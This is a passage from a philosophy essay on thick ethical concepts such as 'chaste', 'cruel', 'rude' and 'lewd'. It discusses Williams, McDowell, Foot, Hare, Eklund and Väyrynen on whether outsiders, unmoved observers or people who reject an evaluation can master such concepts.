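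Moore notes that the case would be simple if "chaste" had separable descriptive and evaluative parts. The girl would have given up the praise and kept the description, so she could still know the same facts about the miller's daughter under another name. Saying that reflection had destroyed her knowledge would then be a paradoxical way of making a harmless point. Kirchin, drawing on Moore, adds that people who drop a thick concept don't usually adopt a neutral word for the same group of things. Even if they could, they would no longer see why anyone should group those things together.

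The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the girl may not have to lose the concept. She might keep it and use it to criticise, or put it away because she no longer has a use for it. But if she could keep it without any of its traditional evaluation, its evaluative point would not be essential to it. Moore defends Williams's claim that we can recognise ethical knowledge we don't share, but is much more sceptical of the claim that reflection prevents people from going back. Kirchin thinks Williams was too pessimistic, since someone who compares her society with others may become more confident in its concepts.

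One can also doubt that the hypertraditional society is possible. Many philosophers hold that thin concepts are prior to thick ones, so that nobody could understand "chaste" without some grasp of "good". If they are right, the villagers must have thin concepts, even if they never talk about them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia observes, this would also make the villagers' thick concept easier for outsiders to grasp. Which things are good or bad would partly determine where the concept applies, and an outsider may be able to judge that without imagining the villagers' outlook. But if Williams is right that a society could have only thick concepts, the concepts "good" and "bad" may give a visitor very little help.

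### Which point does an outsider have to grasp?

The hypertraditional society also tests the claim that mastering a concept requires grasping its point. Its members have mastered "chaste" if anyone has, but they have never asked what the concept is for. Matthieu Queloz distinguishes four things philosophers may mean by a concept's point, which he calls its inferential, evaluative, animating and practical points. The island taboo on shark illustrates the differences.

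| Kind of point | What it is | In the case of shark |
|---|---|---|
| Inferential | What follows from applying the concept | If the stew is taboo, one shouldn't eat it, and anyone who has must wash in the sea |
| Evaluative | What people value or mind about the things it applies to | Eating shark shows contempt for the drowned |
| Animating | What actually moves people to use the concept | One man fears the dead, and another fears his mother-in-law |
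| Practical | What having the concept does for the people who have it | The taboo happens to keep them from eating meat that would make them ill |

An islander can apply the concept without knowing its practical point. If the meat is harmful, the islanders may not have noticed, and a visiting doctor who discovered the harm would not learn from it whether smoothing a paddle with sharkskin is taboo. Islanders also don't all need to be moved by the same animating point. The man who fears his mother-in-law may be as good at spotting taboo dishes as the man who fears the dead.

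Some grasp of the inferential point seems necessary. A person who could pick out every taboo dish but had no idea that being taboo was a reason not to eat it would know the concept's extension but hardly understand the concept. But knowing what follows from the stew's being taboo doesn't tell anyone whether it is taboo. The evaluative point is the one that matters for extending the concept to new cases, and it is the one McDowell thought an outsider needed to grasp.

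Pryor (2009), in *Thick concepts, reflection, and the loss of ethical knowledge*, argues that groups develop thick concepts because they already have an interest in regulating how people treat one another. They pick out certain characteristics because encouraging or discouraging them serves that interest. Pryor concludes that properly understanding a thick concept requires grasping why the group picked out those characteristics. This requirement is more plausible if it means knowing what the group cares about. Requiring knowledge of the concept's history or social function would be too demanding, since most insiders lack it. A villager can know that chastity matters because of what it shows about a woman's loyalty, without having a theory of how this helps the village.

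Distinguishing the kinds of point also removes an apparent contradiction. Philosophers sometimes explain what a concept is for and expect us to learn something. If mastering the concept required knowing what it was for, every competent user would already know the explanation. But such an explanation usually gives the practical point, which competent users need not know.

### The observer who only predicts

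The researcher on the island can draw on her own experience, since she respects the dead and knows what it is to be disgusted by food. An observer from Mars might have no such experience. Suppose nobody on Mars forbids, blames or is ashamed of anything, and the Martian can't imagine minding what anyone eats. After centuries of recording the islanders' conversations, it can predict almost without error what they will call taboo. Does it have the concept of taboo, or only a theory of the people who have it?

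The researcher and the Martian reach their answers in different ways. When the canoe builder picks up his sharkskin, the researcher thinks about the drowned and what would show contempt for them, while the Martian thinks about how the islanders have responded to several thousand other tools. If two researchers disagree about the paddle, they can argue about whether rubbing is as bad as eating, whereas a disagreement between two Martians means that one of them has wrongly predicted the islanders' response.

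A Martian that is good at predicting the islanders' judgments can still correct them to some extent. Suppose a cook serves shark and says it is tuna. The islanders call the stew permissible, and a Martian that predicted only their words would have to agree. But it can also predict what they would say if they knew the stew contained shark, and it can tell them. It might also correct their inconsistencies. If the islanders excuse the chief's brother for something they condemn in everyone else, and have always withdrawn such excuses when someone pointed them out, the Martian can predict that they would withdraw this one.

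Mistakes that people make even when they know all the facts are more difficult. After a fisherman drowns, the islanders begin to say that it is taboo to draw water for his widow. They know all the facts, and they treat all such widows alike. Then an old woman argues that the taboo exists to honour the drowned, and that leaving a man's wife thirsty does not honour him. The researcher can see that this is a good argument, and might have thought of it first, although she doesn't believe that the drowned are in the sharks or anywhere else. An outsider who imagines the outlook can therefore tell a whole community that it has misunderstood its own ideal. The visitor who rejected the villagers' way of sharing out grain could correct them in the same way.

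The Martian can predict whether the old woman will persuade people, but it can also predict that a trader who wants the widow's well will bring them round to the opposite view with a feast and a speech. It needs a way to tell that only the first change of mind would be a correction. Counting only the opinions people would reach when calm, sober and unbribed would not be enough, because calm people can be wrong about how to treat a widow, and someone in tears may be the first to notice the mistake. To choose the right conditions, the Martian would have to know what helps a person judge such matters well, which is difficult for someone who can't see what there is to judge.

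A piano tuner with no ear for pitch can do his job with an electronic meter, and can even correct musicians who hear perfectly well. If he had to rely on the audience's faces instead, he could still find most of the bad notes, but he would miss a flat piano that the audience had grown used to. The Martian is like the tuner without a meter, because it has only the islanders' reactions to go on. It could add later reactions to its records, including what the islanders' grandchildren will say about the widow, and each addition would make it harder to find a case it gets wrong. Whether it would ever miss anything depends on whether the islanders could be wrong about what is taboo in a way that neither they nor their descendants would ever recognise.

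The Martian, then, has much of the mastery we were looking for, in the ordinary sense of the word. It handles new cases and catches many mistakes. But it seems wrong to say that it has the concept of taboo, because it has no view about whether anything is taboo apart from what the islanders say or would say. Suppose a fever damages the islanders' memories and they all begin eating shark. An islander who had been away would return and say that they were breaking the taboo. The Martian can agree with him by deciding to predict what they would have said before the fever. But if they had given up the taboo after a long argument, the Martian would have to decide whether to keep using the old predictions, and in both cases it would need to distinguish a loss of judgment from a change of mind.

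All this assumes that the Martian's predictions are accurate, which McDowell questions in his disentangling argument, and an imaginary Martian is no evidence against him. If a real observer predicted the verdicts this well, the simplest theory that fitted the records might contain something like "they condemn whatever shows contempt for the drowned", along with much information about what islanders find contemptuous. An observer with that theory would know the evaluative point as a fact about the islanders, and could use it to work out what they ought to say about the widow. The observer still might not understand why anyone would care, and it is hard to say which of its verdicts, if any, would be worse as a result.

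## Can someone see a situation as a virtuous person does and not be moved?

In *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970), Iris Murdoch described a woman who thinks her son has married beneath him. She finds her daughter-in-law good-hearted but vulgar, noisy and childish. The woman is always polite and never lets this show. Murdoch supposes that the couple then move abroad, so the woman no longer has to be polite to her daughter-in-law, but she keeps thinking about the girl. It occurs to her that she is old-fashioned, perhaps a snob and certainly jealous, and she decides to look again. In time she comes to see the girl as simple rather than vulgar, and youthful rather than childish.

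Murdoch wanted a case in which something morally important happens without anyone behaving differently. The woman has learned nothing new about the girl's clothes or voice, but she now applies different thick concepts to the girl. Murdoch thought just and loving attention lets people see one another as they are. The example depends on the later view being truer, but people can deceive themselves out of fondness as easily as out of jealousy. Still, most people have changed their minds about someone in this way and felt they had been unfair before.

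The mother-in-law behaved well before she saw the girl justly. McDowell considered the reverse case, in which someone sees what a good person sees and does nothing about it. He denied that anyone could see all of it and still do nothing. If he was right, an observer who doesn't care about other people's distress has at best an incomplete view of what a kind person sees, and may also make mistakes about what is kind.

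### What a kind person sees

McDowell first defended this view in "Are Moral Requirements Hypothetical Imperatives?" (1978), a reply to Philippa Foot. Bakhurst (2022), in *Categorical Moral Requirements*, explains that Foot had compared moral requirements with the rules of etiquette, clubs and games. A club's rules don't refer to what members want, but they give reasons only to people who belong. Foot thought moral reasons similarly depend on people's deep concerns. McDowell held that to have a moral reason is to see some feature of a situation as calling for an act. If a woman's joke has embarrassed a colleague, his embarrassment is a reason for her to apologise, and she doesn't need a separate desire to make it one.

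Most philosophers of action at the time disagreed. They followed Hume in thinking that a belief can't move anyone to act without a desire. A man who believes there is beer in the fridge won't get up for it unless he wants beer. On the Humean view, a kind person and a callous one can have the same neutral picture of the facts, but the kind person also wants to help. Hare divided thick concepts into a description and an attitude, and the Humean view similarly divides motives into a belief and a desire.

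McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, described kindness as a reliable sensitivity to what situations require, and called it "a sort of perceptual capacity". A lioness defending her cubs acts from instinct, but a kind person acts because she is aware that the situation calls for it. If she visited a sick neighbour only to improve her reputation, the visit would not be an act of kindness. So what she is aware of must be her whole reason. The argument then goes as follows:

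1. A kind person's view of the situation explains her kind act, without an added desire.
2. Anyone who fully shared that view would be moved as she is.
3. So whoever is unmoved does not fully share it.

McDowell could agree that kind people want to help. Bakhurst explains that, for McDowell, this desire is a consequence of seeing what there is reason to do, and we understand the desire by understanding what the person sees.

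Premise 2 doesn't follow from premise 1 alone. A spark can explain why a barn burned down, even though the same spark would have gone out in a wet barn. Similarly, someone might share the kind person's view but be in a state that stops it from having its usual effect. McDowell discussed this gap in his footnotes. It could be filled by saying that virtue consists of the sensitivity together with freedom from obstructive states, but he preferred to say that an obstruction prevents the person from fully achieving the view.

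### Why no rule can replace the view

A Humean might say that the kind person knows a general rule that one should comfort friends in trouble, perceives only the plain fact that a friend is in trouble, and deduces what to do. Anyone could perceive the same fact, and accepting the rule could just be a matter of what she wants.

McDowell answered that what a virtuous person knows is uncodifiable, meaning that no set of rules captures it in a way that settles every case. Consider the rule "If a friend is in trouble and would welcome comfort, leave the party and comfort her." Following it would be wrong if you had promised to watch a toddler playing near the pond, if three people were already comforting the friend, or if she was crying about something you said to her. Even with these exceptions added, the rule would still give the wrong answer in other cases. Aristotle thought that the best generalisations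 about how to behave hold only for the most part, and McDowell drew on Wittgenstein's discussion of rules to argue that judgments can be consistent without following a formula.

The toddler example also shows why McDowell thought an ordinary desire could not complete the explanation. A woman's concern for her friend and her knowledge that the friend is in trouble make sense of her going to the friend. But they would make just as much sense of it if she left the toddler by the pond to go, knowing she shouldn't. To explain why a virtuous person acts on one concern rather than another, we have to mention her whole conception of how to live. If that conception can't be codified, it can't be a fixed ranking of concerns. It shows in which fact she sees as the important one, or in McDowell's terms the salient one, on a given occasion.

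The Humean therefore has to say which desire, added to the neutral facts, produces the virtuous person's view. Concern for friends is not enough. The virtuous person's conception of how to live might be enough, but McDowell argued that we can't understand that conception apart from the way she sees particular situations. So it isn't something separate that we could add to the neutral facts to produce her view.

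Sinhababu (2016), in *Virtue, Desire, and Silencing Reasons*, replies that desires can be uncodifiable too. He couldn't write down rules that ranked everyone by how attractive he found them, because attraction involves many desires that often point in different directions. Moral desires may be just as numerous and complicated. This seems right, so the lack of rules doesn't favour perception over desire. McDowell can still say that we identify a virtuous person's guiding desire only through her way of seeing things. But she may still have that desire, even if it is hard to describe.

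### Four guests at a party

McDowell's example is of someone who misses a pleasant party to talk to a friend in trouble. Suppose the friend, Ruth, is at the party too. She takes a phone call, goes outside and sits crying on the back step, just as a band starts to play. Four of her friends can see her through the window.

Anna, who is virtuous, loves dancing, but she goes out to Ruth at once, and it doesn't occur to her that the band is a reason to stay inside. Ben, who is self-controlled, also goes out and is just as gentle with Ruth, but he has to make himself go, and he keeps listening to the music through the door. Clara, who is weak-willed, thinks she ought to go out, but she stays for one more song, then four more. Daniel, who is indifferent, correctly remarks that Ruth is upset and would like company, but he isn't moved to join her.

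Aristotle distinguished virtue from mere self-control, which philosophers call continence. McDowell thought that this distinction makes no sense if the virtuous person weighs reasons. Suppose Ruth's need has a weight of 10 and the music has a weight of 3. Anna and Ben both judge that the need outweighs the music, and go outside. But if Anna gives the music a weight of 3, there seems to be nothing wrong with her feeling a proportionate inclination to stay, and she would then be no different from Ben.

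McDowell concluded that Ruth's need silences the music, so that for the moment it is no reason for Anna to stay. He had written in 1978 that virtue's requirements, properly appreciated, "are not weighed with other reasons at all". Anna may still love dancing, just as Aristotle's courageous man still values his life. Competing considerations can also help settle what virtue requires. McDowell allows that whether courage requires facing a danger depends partly on how grave the danger is compared with what facing it would achieve. Once courage does require facing it, the danger is no longer a reason to run away. Similarly, if Anna's dying father were playing with the band for the last time, kindness might not require her to go out to Ruth.

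| Guest | Goes out to Ruth? | How the guest regards the music | McDowell's explanation | A Humean explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna (virtuous) | Yes | As no reason to stay | She sees the situation fully | She wants Ruth to have comfort, and knows she won't stay |
| Ben (self-controlled) | Yes, with an effort | As a reason to stay, but a weaker one | He doesn't fully share Anna's view | He wants both, but wants to comfort Ruth more |
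| Clara (weak-willed) | No | As a reason to stay, but a weaker one | A desire clouds her view | She wants the music more, whatever she thinks she ought to do |
| Daniel (indifferent) | No | As a reason to stay, with nothing against it | He lacks Anna's view | He knows the facts but lacks the desire |

McDowell's view surprisingly implies that Ben sees the situation less well than Anna does, even though he does everything right. Ben could probably answer any question about Ruth as well as Anna could. Many people would say that he and Anna see the same thing, but he finds it harder to act on.

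Noordhof (1999) explains in *Moral requirements are still not rational requirements* that, on McDowell's view, people who lack virtue may have some idea of cruelty without seeing it "in its true colours". They lack something like a perceptual capacity, which need not be a failure of rationality. So on this view Daniel isn't necessarily irrational, and there may be no argument that would get him out of his chair.

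Sinhababu agrees that some considerations are silenced, or drop out of deliberation, but he explains this in terms of desire. Suppose he has to supervise an exam on the evening of a party. He knows he is too responsible to leave his students without an exam, so he thinks of the party wistfully and doesn't weigh whether to go. He would feel much the same if the party were on another continent. Immoral desires can also silence moral reasons. Sinhababu recalls eating meat while recognising that animals suffered for it, without weighing their suffering against the taste of sausage. He therefore sees no need for a special moral perception to explain silencing.

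The sausage example shows that silencing isn't a mark of virtue, but his explanation works less well for Ben, because knowing what one will do doesn't always stop temptation. Ben may know from long experience that he always goes out to his friends in the end, and still argue for one more song. A Humean could still add that temptation stops only when the competing desire is weak or the person's attention is elsewhere, and McDowell has not ruled this out.

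### Too depressed to get up

Michael Stocker's "Desiring the Bad" (1979) contains a more serious objection to premise 2. Stocker argued that tiredness, illness, despair and apathy can reduce people's desire to do good without changing their belief about how much good there is to do. Part of the misery of such states can be seeing all the good one could do and lacking the will to do it.

Imagine that Anna is at a similar party a year later, after months of depression. She sees Ruth crying on the step again. Anna knows what Ruth needs and remembers how readily she went out last time, but she stays where she is. She may be able to describe Ruth's distress better than anyone else in the room. It seems odd to insist that Anna must have stopped seeing something about Ruth.

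McDowell's account of weak-willed people doesn't explain Anna's case. Following Aristotle, he held that a desire to do something else clouds their view. That fits Clara, who wants to dance, but Anna doesn't want to dance or do anything else. McDowell would have to say that depression itself prevents her from fully seeing the situation as a kind person does.

Depression can make everything seem flat and pointless, and a depressed person might notice that a friend is crying without feeling that it calls for anything from her. But other depressed people feel terribly guilty about not helping. Anna may sit there thinking that Ruth needs her and that she is letting Ruth down. Her guilt is good evidence that she still sees what the situation requires.

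A defender of McDowell could retreat to the position he mentioned in his footnote, that virtue is the sensitivity together with freedom from obstructive states. A kind person's view of the situation would then still explain her act without an added desire, as the spark explains the fire. But the conclusion would be weaker, because someone might fully share her view and be unmoved because of illness or exhaustion.

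Depression gives less support to the idea that an outsider could see everything a kind person sees. Anna cared about her friends during the years when she learned to recognise what they needed. Her case suggests that someone can still see what a kind person sees after losing the motivation, but it doesn't show that Daniel could have learned to see it if he had never cared about anybody.

### Belief and desire in one state

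Michael Smith, in "The Humean Theory of Motivation" (1987) and *The Moral Problem* (1994), argued against the idea that one mental state could function as both a belief and a desire. Philosophers sometimes call such a state a "besire". If Anna's view of Ruth is knowledge and is also enough to move her, it seems to be a besire.

The objection relies on a difference known as direction of fit. A belief should fit the world, so if Anna believes that Ruth has company and then sees her alone, the belief tends to disappear. A desire has the opposite direction of fit, so if Anna wants Ruth to have company and sees her alone, the desire tends to remain and move Anna to do something about it. Suppose a single state of Anna's is both a belief and a desire that Ruth has company. When she sees Ruth alone, this state should both disappear and remain, which is impossible.

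*Virtue as knowledge* (Little, 1997) defends the view that virtue is a kind of knowledge against objections of this sort. A state can, without contradiction, be belief-like towards one proposition and desire-like towards another. Anna believes that Ruth's distress calls for comfort, and she is moved to comfort Ruth. Seeing Ruth alone gives Anna no reason to give up that belief. If she learned that Ruth was only rehearsing for a play, she would give it up and would no longer be moved to go outside.

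Smith also argued that even if the belief and the desire usually occur together, it always seems possible to have one without the other. Weak-willed and depressed people apparently still believe what they always believed but are no longer moved by it. If someone can have the belief without the desire, the two are separate states.

A defender of virtue as knowledge will reply that this assumes what Smith has to prove. The defender agrees that Clara can believe she ought to go out and still not go, but denies that Clara's belief is the state Anna is in. Smith can't refute the defender just by describing unmoved people who have the same beliefs as Anna, since whether they have the same state of mind is the point in dispute. This reply shows that McDowell's view is coherent, but it gives no reason to think the view is true, and the depressed Anna still looks like a counterexample.

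Smith still connects moral judgment to motivation. Noordhof quotes his principle that someone who judges an act right is motivated to do it if she is "practically rational". On this account, the depressed Anna judges correctly but is irrational in not being moved by her judgment. McDowell instead finds the fault in how she sees the situation. Smith's description seems to fit her guilt better.

### Is the claim true by definition?

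If a person counts as fully seeing Ruth's distress only if they are moved to help, premise 2 is true but uninformative. McDowell comes close to saying this when he holds that we can understand salience, in his sense, only as seeing something as a reason for acting that silences all others. Someone who sees Ruth's need as salient is therefore in a practical state by definition.

To make the claim informative, McDowell's defenders need some sign of incomplete vision other than the failure to act. For example, we might ask each guest what would comfort Ruth, what would make things worse, and how they could tell if she wanted to be alone. If Clara and Daniel answered less well than Anna, that would be evidence they had missed something. If they answered just as well, the only evidence that they had missed anything would be that they stayed inside.

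McDowell might object to this test. He thought philosophers were wrong to expect to recognise the rationality of virtue from outside the virtuous person's outlook, and a set of questions that an indifferent person could mark might seem to be another attempt to do so. He also offered his discussion of weakness of will only as a reason not to dismiss the view out of hand. A definition that connects seeing with acting may be useful in an account of virtue if it helps explain why we bring up children to notice things and care about them at the same time. But we can't tell from it whether Daniel will make mistakes about Ruth. By that definition he lacks the full view because he isn't moved, but he could still get every question about her right.

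### Attention or emotion?

More recent writers have tried to describe this sensitivity in psychological terms. Lawrence Blum described two subway passengers, one of whom is distinctly aware that a woman is uncomfortable, while the other isn't paying much attention to her. Jonna Vance and Preston Werner argued in 2022 that attention of this kind can serve every purpose for which philosophers like McDowell need moral perception. They claimed that people's attention tends to go to the features that make acts wrong or cruel, such as somebody wincing in pain, but not that people literally see the wrongness or cruelty.

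Hutton (2023), in *What Attentional Moral Perception Cannot Do but Emotions Can*, accepts part of this. He agrees that attention helps virtuous people notice what others overlook, judge it accurately, and recognise that a situation raises a moral question. To support the point about accuracy, he cites experiments in which an arrow directs people's attention towards or away from the place on a screen where a target is about to appear. People report the target's features more accurately when the arrow points to the right place. It is reasonable to expect that people also judge a stranger's suffering more accurately when they attend to it, though these experiments concern simpler things.

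But Hutton argues that attention alone can't give anyone moral knowledge. A person who pays attention can learn that someone winced, but not that it was wrong to make him wince. Apart from a few trivial cases, there may be no valid inference from purely non-moral facts to a moral conclusion. Some relevant facts are also invisible. To judge a remark that contains a coded racial insult, for example, a listener needs to know about social relations and how people have been using the words.

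Hutton's main example is Tolstoy, who believed as a young man that progress could justify capital punishment. Then he watched an execution in Paris. When he saw the heads come away from the bodies and heard them thump into the box, he became certain that no theory of progress could justify it. He already knew what a guillotine does, so Hutton thinks that attending closely to the facts cannot explain the change. He suggests that horror and repugnance made the execution seem wrong to Tolstoy, who then revised his theory to fit those feelings.

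Emotions are not obviously reliable guides, however. Another spectator might have enjoyed the execution and thought better of the guillotine afterwards. Hutton holds that virtuous people must have emotions that fit the moral facts, and that they acquire these emotions partly through upbringing. He argues that even a somewhat unreliable emotion can lead to knowledge if the person is alert to signs that it is misleading. For example, a man angered by a remark may look again, notice a wry smile and realise that the remark was a friendly joke. This defence assumes that knowledge requires a reliable ability, not a proof. It also assumes that people are good at spotting their own mistaken emotions, though the mother-in-law managed this only after much effort.

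If Hutton is right, sensitivity involves more than the perception of facts that McDowell described, though McDowell may not have meant perception very literally, since he also wrote of the "training of feelings". But having an emotion is different from being moved to act. Clara may feel very sorry for Ruth throughout the five songs without being moved to act. An account of moral knowledge based on emotion therefore doesn't establish premise 2, even if it shows that someone with no feelings about cruelty would lack the usual way of finding out what is wrong with it.

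Sinhababu thinks that desire directs attention. He compares a hungry person who sees strawberries with a kind person who sees a pedestrian with a broken leg. The hungry person thinks about how to buy the strawberries and gets impatient if the queue is slow, just as the kind person thinks about calling an ambulance and gets impatient if her phone is slow to start. Someone who has just eaten may ignore the strawberries, and a callous person may ignore the pedestrian or think about robbing him. On McDowell's, Hutton's and Sinhababu's accounts, kind people readily notice what calls for kindness, but the three disagree about whether perception, emotion or desire is responsible.

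### Being kind and knowing what is kind

McDowell's argument about virtue is not directly about words. He allowed that a kind person might not have the concept of kindness. She might think of going out to Ruth as "the thing to do", and leave a more articulate observer to classify it as kind. If a person can be kind without being able to apply "kind", we need a further argument to show that nobody can apply it well without being kind.

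McDowell's belief in the unity of the virtues might supply one. He thought that a genuine virtue leads only to right conduct, so a person with the virtue of kindness must also recognise when fairness or a promise matters more. In this strict sense, someone who comforts Ruth but leaves a toddler alone by the pond has not shown kindness. To apply "kind" in the same sense, Daniel would have to judge what a person ought to do all things considered, and his indifference might well make him bad at this. But people don't normally use the word so strictly. Most would say it was kind to comfort Ruth and irresponsible to leave the child.

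Even in the strict sense, Daniel might not have to be moved. McDowell wrote that to understand a virtuous person's actions we must "share, or at least comprehend" her sense of what is salient. He added in a footnote that someone can appreciate what it is like to be inside a way of thinking without being inside it, if it is close enough to one of his own. Such a person is very like Williams's sympathetic observer. Daniel has presumably wanted company when he was miserable, and that may be close enough for him to work out what Anna sees in Ruth's situation.

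The connection between caring and noticing supports a limited claim about the use of words like "cruel". A person who doesn't care about other people's feelings will often fail to call a remark cruel because he didn't notice that it hurt anyone, although a bully may notice sooner than most. This is a handicap because people usually have to notice the facts of a new case for themselves. But the outsider in McDowell's disentangling argument is supposed to fail even when somebody has told him all the neutral facts.

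The argument about virtue gives little reason to expect that. Anna can still recognise kindness when she is depressed, and perhaps Daniel can too. If the host asks him the next morning who was kind to Ruth, he can correctly say that Anna and Ben were and that Clara stayed inside, even if he can't imagine why anyone would spend the evening on a cold step.

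## Can someone who rejects the evaluation still use the word correctly?

Daniel doesn't care about Ruth, but he has nothing against kindness. A bully may understand cruelty much better than Daniel understands kindness, and still see nothing wrong with cruelty. Väyrynen (2011), in *Thick Concepts and Variability*, describes a bully whose victims' angry parents say that bullying is cruel. If the bully doesn't grasp that they are condemning it, he doesn't understand what they are trying to tell him. That could be because he hasn't learned the word "cruel", or because he knows the word and misses something else.

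On the standard view, the evaluation is part of what "cruel" means, so this bully misunderstands the word, much like someone who thinks a bachelor is any man who lives alone. On the alternative view, "cruel" means something like "taking pleasure in making others suffer", and people can use the word to condemn an act because they object to such pleasure. The bully then has a moral fault, but he needn't be confused about the word.

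A harder case is a bully who knows exactly what the parents mean. He agrees that it was cruel to hide a short-sighted boy's glasses before an exam, but he sees no reason not to do it. He can also judge whether the word fits new cases. When a teacher calls a girl cruel for telling a friend just before an audition that she is singing flat, he can point out that the girl was trying to help. He seems to have mastered "cruel" in the ordinary sense of mastery.

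Cruelty may be a favourable example, because bullies have a motive for studying what hurts people. It is harder to imagine someone who despises tact but studies it as closely, though a confidence trickster might be one.

### Can facts force an evaluation on someone?

Philippa Foot's argument about "rude" would leave the second bully little room if it also worked for "cruel". In "Moral Arguments" (1958), Foot attacked what she called the breakdown theory, on which there is no objective way to settle disputes about whether an ethical concept applies. Her argument was roughly this:

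1. A guest's behaviour causes offence by indicating lack of respect.
2. Anyone who accepts this must accept that the behaviour is rude. If he denies it, we can ask him what sort of behaviour is rude, and he will have no answer.
3. "Rude" expresses disapproval, so rude behaviour is bad in at least one way.

A guest who accepts the facts in the first step must therefore accept a criticism of his behaviour, and can't leave the evaluation to other people.

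Eklund notes that if "causes offence" means that somebody actually takes offence, the second step seems false, since a touchy host may take offence at a guest who politely declines another helping. If it means that the offence is justified, the first step is no longer neutral. But Eklund thinks we might still describe a particular act so fully that anyone who knows the word would have to call it rude. For example, we can see that a guest is rude if he yawns in his host's face, tells him that his stories bore everybody, and leaves with the wine he brought, even if we have no general formula for rudeness.

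Hare replied that one could use terms of abuse to argue in the same way. The philosopher Michael Dummett's example of "Boche", an old insult for Germans, shows the problem. According to Eklund, Dummett took two rules to govern the word. One lets us infer that a German man is Boche, and the other lets us infer that a Boche man is cruel. Anyone who accepts both rules can infer from a man's being German that he is cruel, but nobody has to accept this conclusion just because the word exists. People who don't think Germans are cruel refuse to use the word, and Hare thought that people could similarly accept all the facts about the guest without condemning him.

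Foot had partly allowed for this by admitting that a man might reject the whole practice of praising and blaming people as "polite" and "rude". Arguments with him about rudeness would never begin, so they couldn't break down. Marvin Glass later accused her of a lack of nerve, and her concession does seem to grant much of the breakdown theory, since people can then disagree about whether to join the practice.

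But Felka and Franzén point out in *Thick Terms and Secondary Contents* that terms of abuse usually have an easily identifiable neutral counterpart, as "Kraut" has "German". It is much less clear what the neutral counterpart of "rude", "noble" or "heroic" would be. An outsider can find out whom "Boche" applies to by checking people's nationality, but can't identify rudeness that way. So Hare's reply shows that learning a word doesn't oblige anyone to accept the evaluation that goes with it, but not that someone who rejects the evaluation can always find a neutral description to use instead.

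### Refusing to call anything "lewd"

People who reject the values behind a thick word often refuse to use it, as they would refuse to use the slur "Boche". Oscar Wilde said that "the word 'blasphemous' is not a word of mine". Gibbard doesn't share the view of sexuality behind "lewd", and Graham Priest argued in 1997, in effect, that "sexually perverted" presupposes that sex is blameworthy if it doesn't serve some natural purpose. Eklund calls such concepts objectionable. Which concepts a person finds objectionable depends on which values they reject, but most people would find at least one.

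Critics avoid these words instead of saying that they apply to nothing, which is puzzling. Suppose "lewd" meant "sexually overt, and bad for that reason". A critic who thinks nothing is bad for that reason should be willing to say that Mick isn't lewd, whatever he does on stage. But she avoids denials too, as critics of "chaste" do. She might say "He isn't lewd, he's sexually provocative", but then she is correcting the wording, like someone who says that Oliver Hardy isn't fat, he's overweight.

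Eklund concludes that objectionable concepts can be true of things. Some performances are so clearly lewd that it would be odd to deny it. But if a critic who rejects the evaluation admits that Mick's act is lewd, she seems to admit that it is bad, which she doesn't believe.

Eklund's solution depends on what it takes to be competent with a word. He suggests that competence may require accepting sentences such as "if something is lewd, it is bad" only as a default, which a speaker can give up for a reason. Logicians have rejected even basic laws of logic for special reasons, without anyone concluding that they don't know what "if" means. If somebody rejected the same laws for no reason, we would begin to wonder whether he meant what we mean by "if".

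Eklund applies this to two inferences, one from a description of a sexual display to "lewd" and one from "lewd" to "bad". Both may be part of the meaning of "lewd" in this weak sense, even though they can't both be right if the display isn't bad. The word then applies to whatever comes closest to fitting both inferences, if anything comes close enough. So Mick's act may be lewd without being bad. The critic can know this and still avoid the word, because her listeners will take her to accept the second inference.

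This account fits the critic well, because she has a reason for rejecting the inference to "bad". The bully who hides glasses may have no reason for rejecting the inference from "cruel" to "bad", and Eklund's remarks about logic might suggest that he doesn't quite mean what we mean by "cruel". But he knows that people normally count cruelty against an act, and he expects them to demand an excuse when he admits that he was cruel. That seems enough for him to understand the default, even though he ignores it.

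Felka and Franzén explain the critic's reluctance more simply, and their explanation allows "lewd" to mean "bad" in the full sense. Someone who says "Mick isn't lewd, he's a pretty shy guy" suggests that other people are lewd. If she thought nobody was, saying so would have been more informative. The critic avoids the sentence because of this suggestion, even though she thinks the sentence is true.

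This works for remarks about Mick, but the same view implies that the critic should be quite willing to say that nobody is lewd. Some critics might say so, as an atheist might say that nothing is sacred. Others would probably feel that they were still using the prude's word. It would help to know how many critics react in each way, but neither side's examples show this.

### Does the evaluation come from the word or from its use?

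In *The Lewd, the Rude and the Nasty* (2013), Väyrynen argued that the evaluation isn't part of a thick word's meaning. Speakers convey it in conversation, roughly as someone who says she ate some of the cookies conveys that she didn't eat all of them. Philosophers call such a suggestion a conversational implicature. The speaker can take it back without contradiction by adding that she did eat all of them.

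*Thickness and Evaluation*, Eklund's (2014) review of the book, describes two main arguments for the view. One is that speakers can take back the evaluation. Someone might say that, whether or not Madonna's show is lewd, it isn't bad in any way related to sexual display. This sounds acceptable, whereas saying that someone is a bachelor but not a man would sound contradictory. The other argument starts from the critics' reluctance to use "lewd" even in denials, questions and sentences beginning with "if".

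The views differ about how well each bully understands "cruel":

| Where the evaluation comes from | Bully who doesn't realise the parents are condemning him | Bully who agrees he was cruel but sees nothing against it |
|---|---|---|
| The word's meaning | Hasn't fully learned the word | Contradicts himself, unless he is using the word in a muted sense |
| The word's meaning, but only as a default | Hasn't fully learned the word | Can be competent if he understands the default |
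| The word's use in conversation | May know the word but misses what people convey with it | Can understand the word perfectly and have only a moral fault |

On the first view, the second bully could avoid the contradiction by admitting that cruelty is bad but saying he doesn't care. But then he would accept the evaluation without being moved by it, like the people McDowell thought must see a situation incompletely.

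Words like "extravagant" can praise as well as criticise. An American football fan may beg the authorities not to change "this beautiful and brutal game", and Blackburn imagined someone complaining that last year's carnival wasn't lewd enough. Such uses might seem to favour the third view and to suggest that neither the praise nor the condemnation is part of what these words mean.

Väyrynen rejects this argument, although he agrees with its conclusion. Some of the examples involve non-literal speech, and several theories can explain the others, including some that treat the evaluation as part of the meaning. Thin words can change in the same way. Milton's Satan says "Evil, be thou my good", but nobody takes this to show that "evil" is a neutral word.

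Eklund suggests another test of whether an evaluation is part of a word's meaning, using two imaginary communities. One applies "good" to the same things as we do but uses it to condemn them. The other uses "good" to praise but applies it to different things. The second community seems to mean what we mean by "good". The reverse seems true of "athletic", because people who apply it to the same things as we do seem to share our meaning even if they despise athletes. Eklund thinks "lewd" would change its meaning in either case, which suggests that its meaning includes both the description and the evaluation.

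He admits that such thought experiments are speculative. They also concern whole communities, and the bully belongs to ours. If everyone at the bully's school used "cruel" as a compliment, they might have a new word. But the bully learned "cruel" from people who use it to condemn, and he relies on that use when he taunts a victim by asking, "Am I being cruel?"

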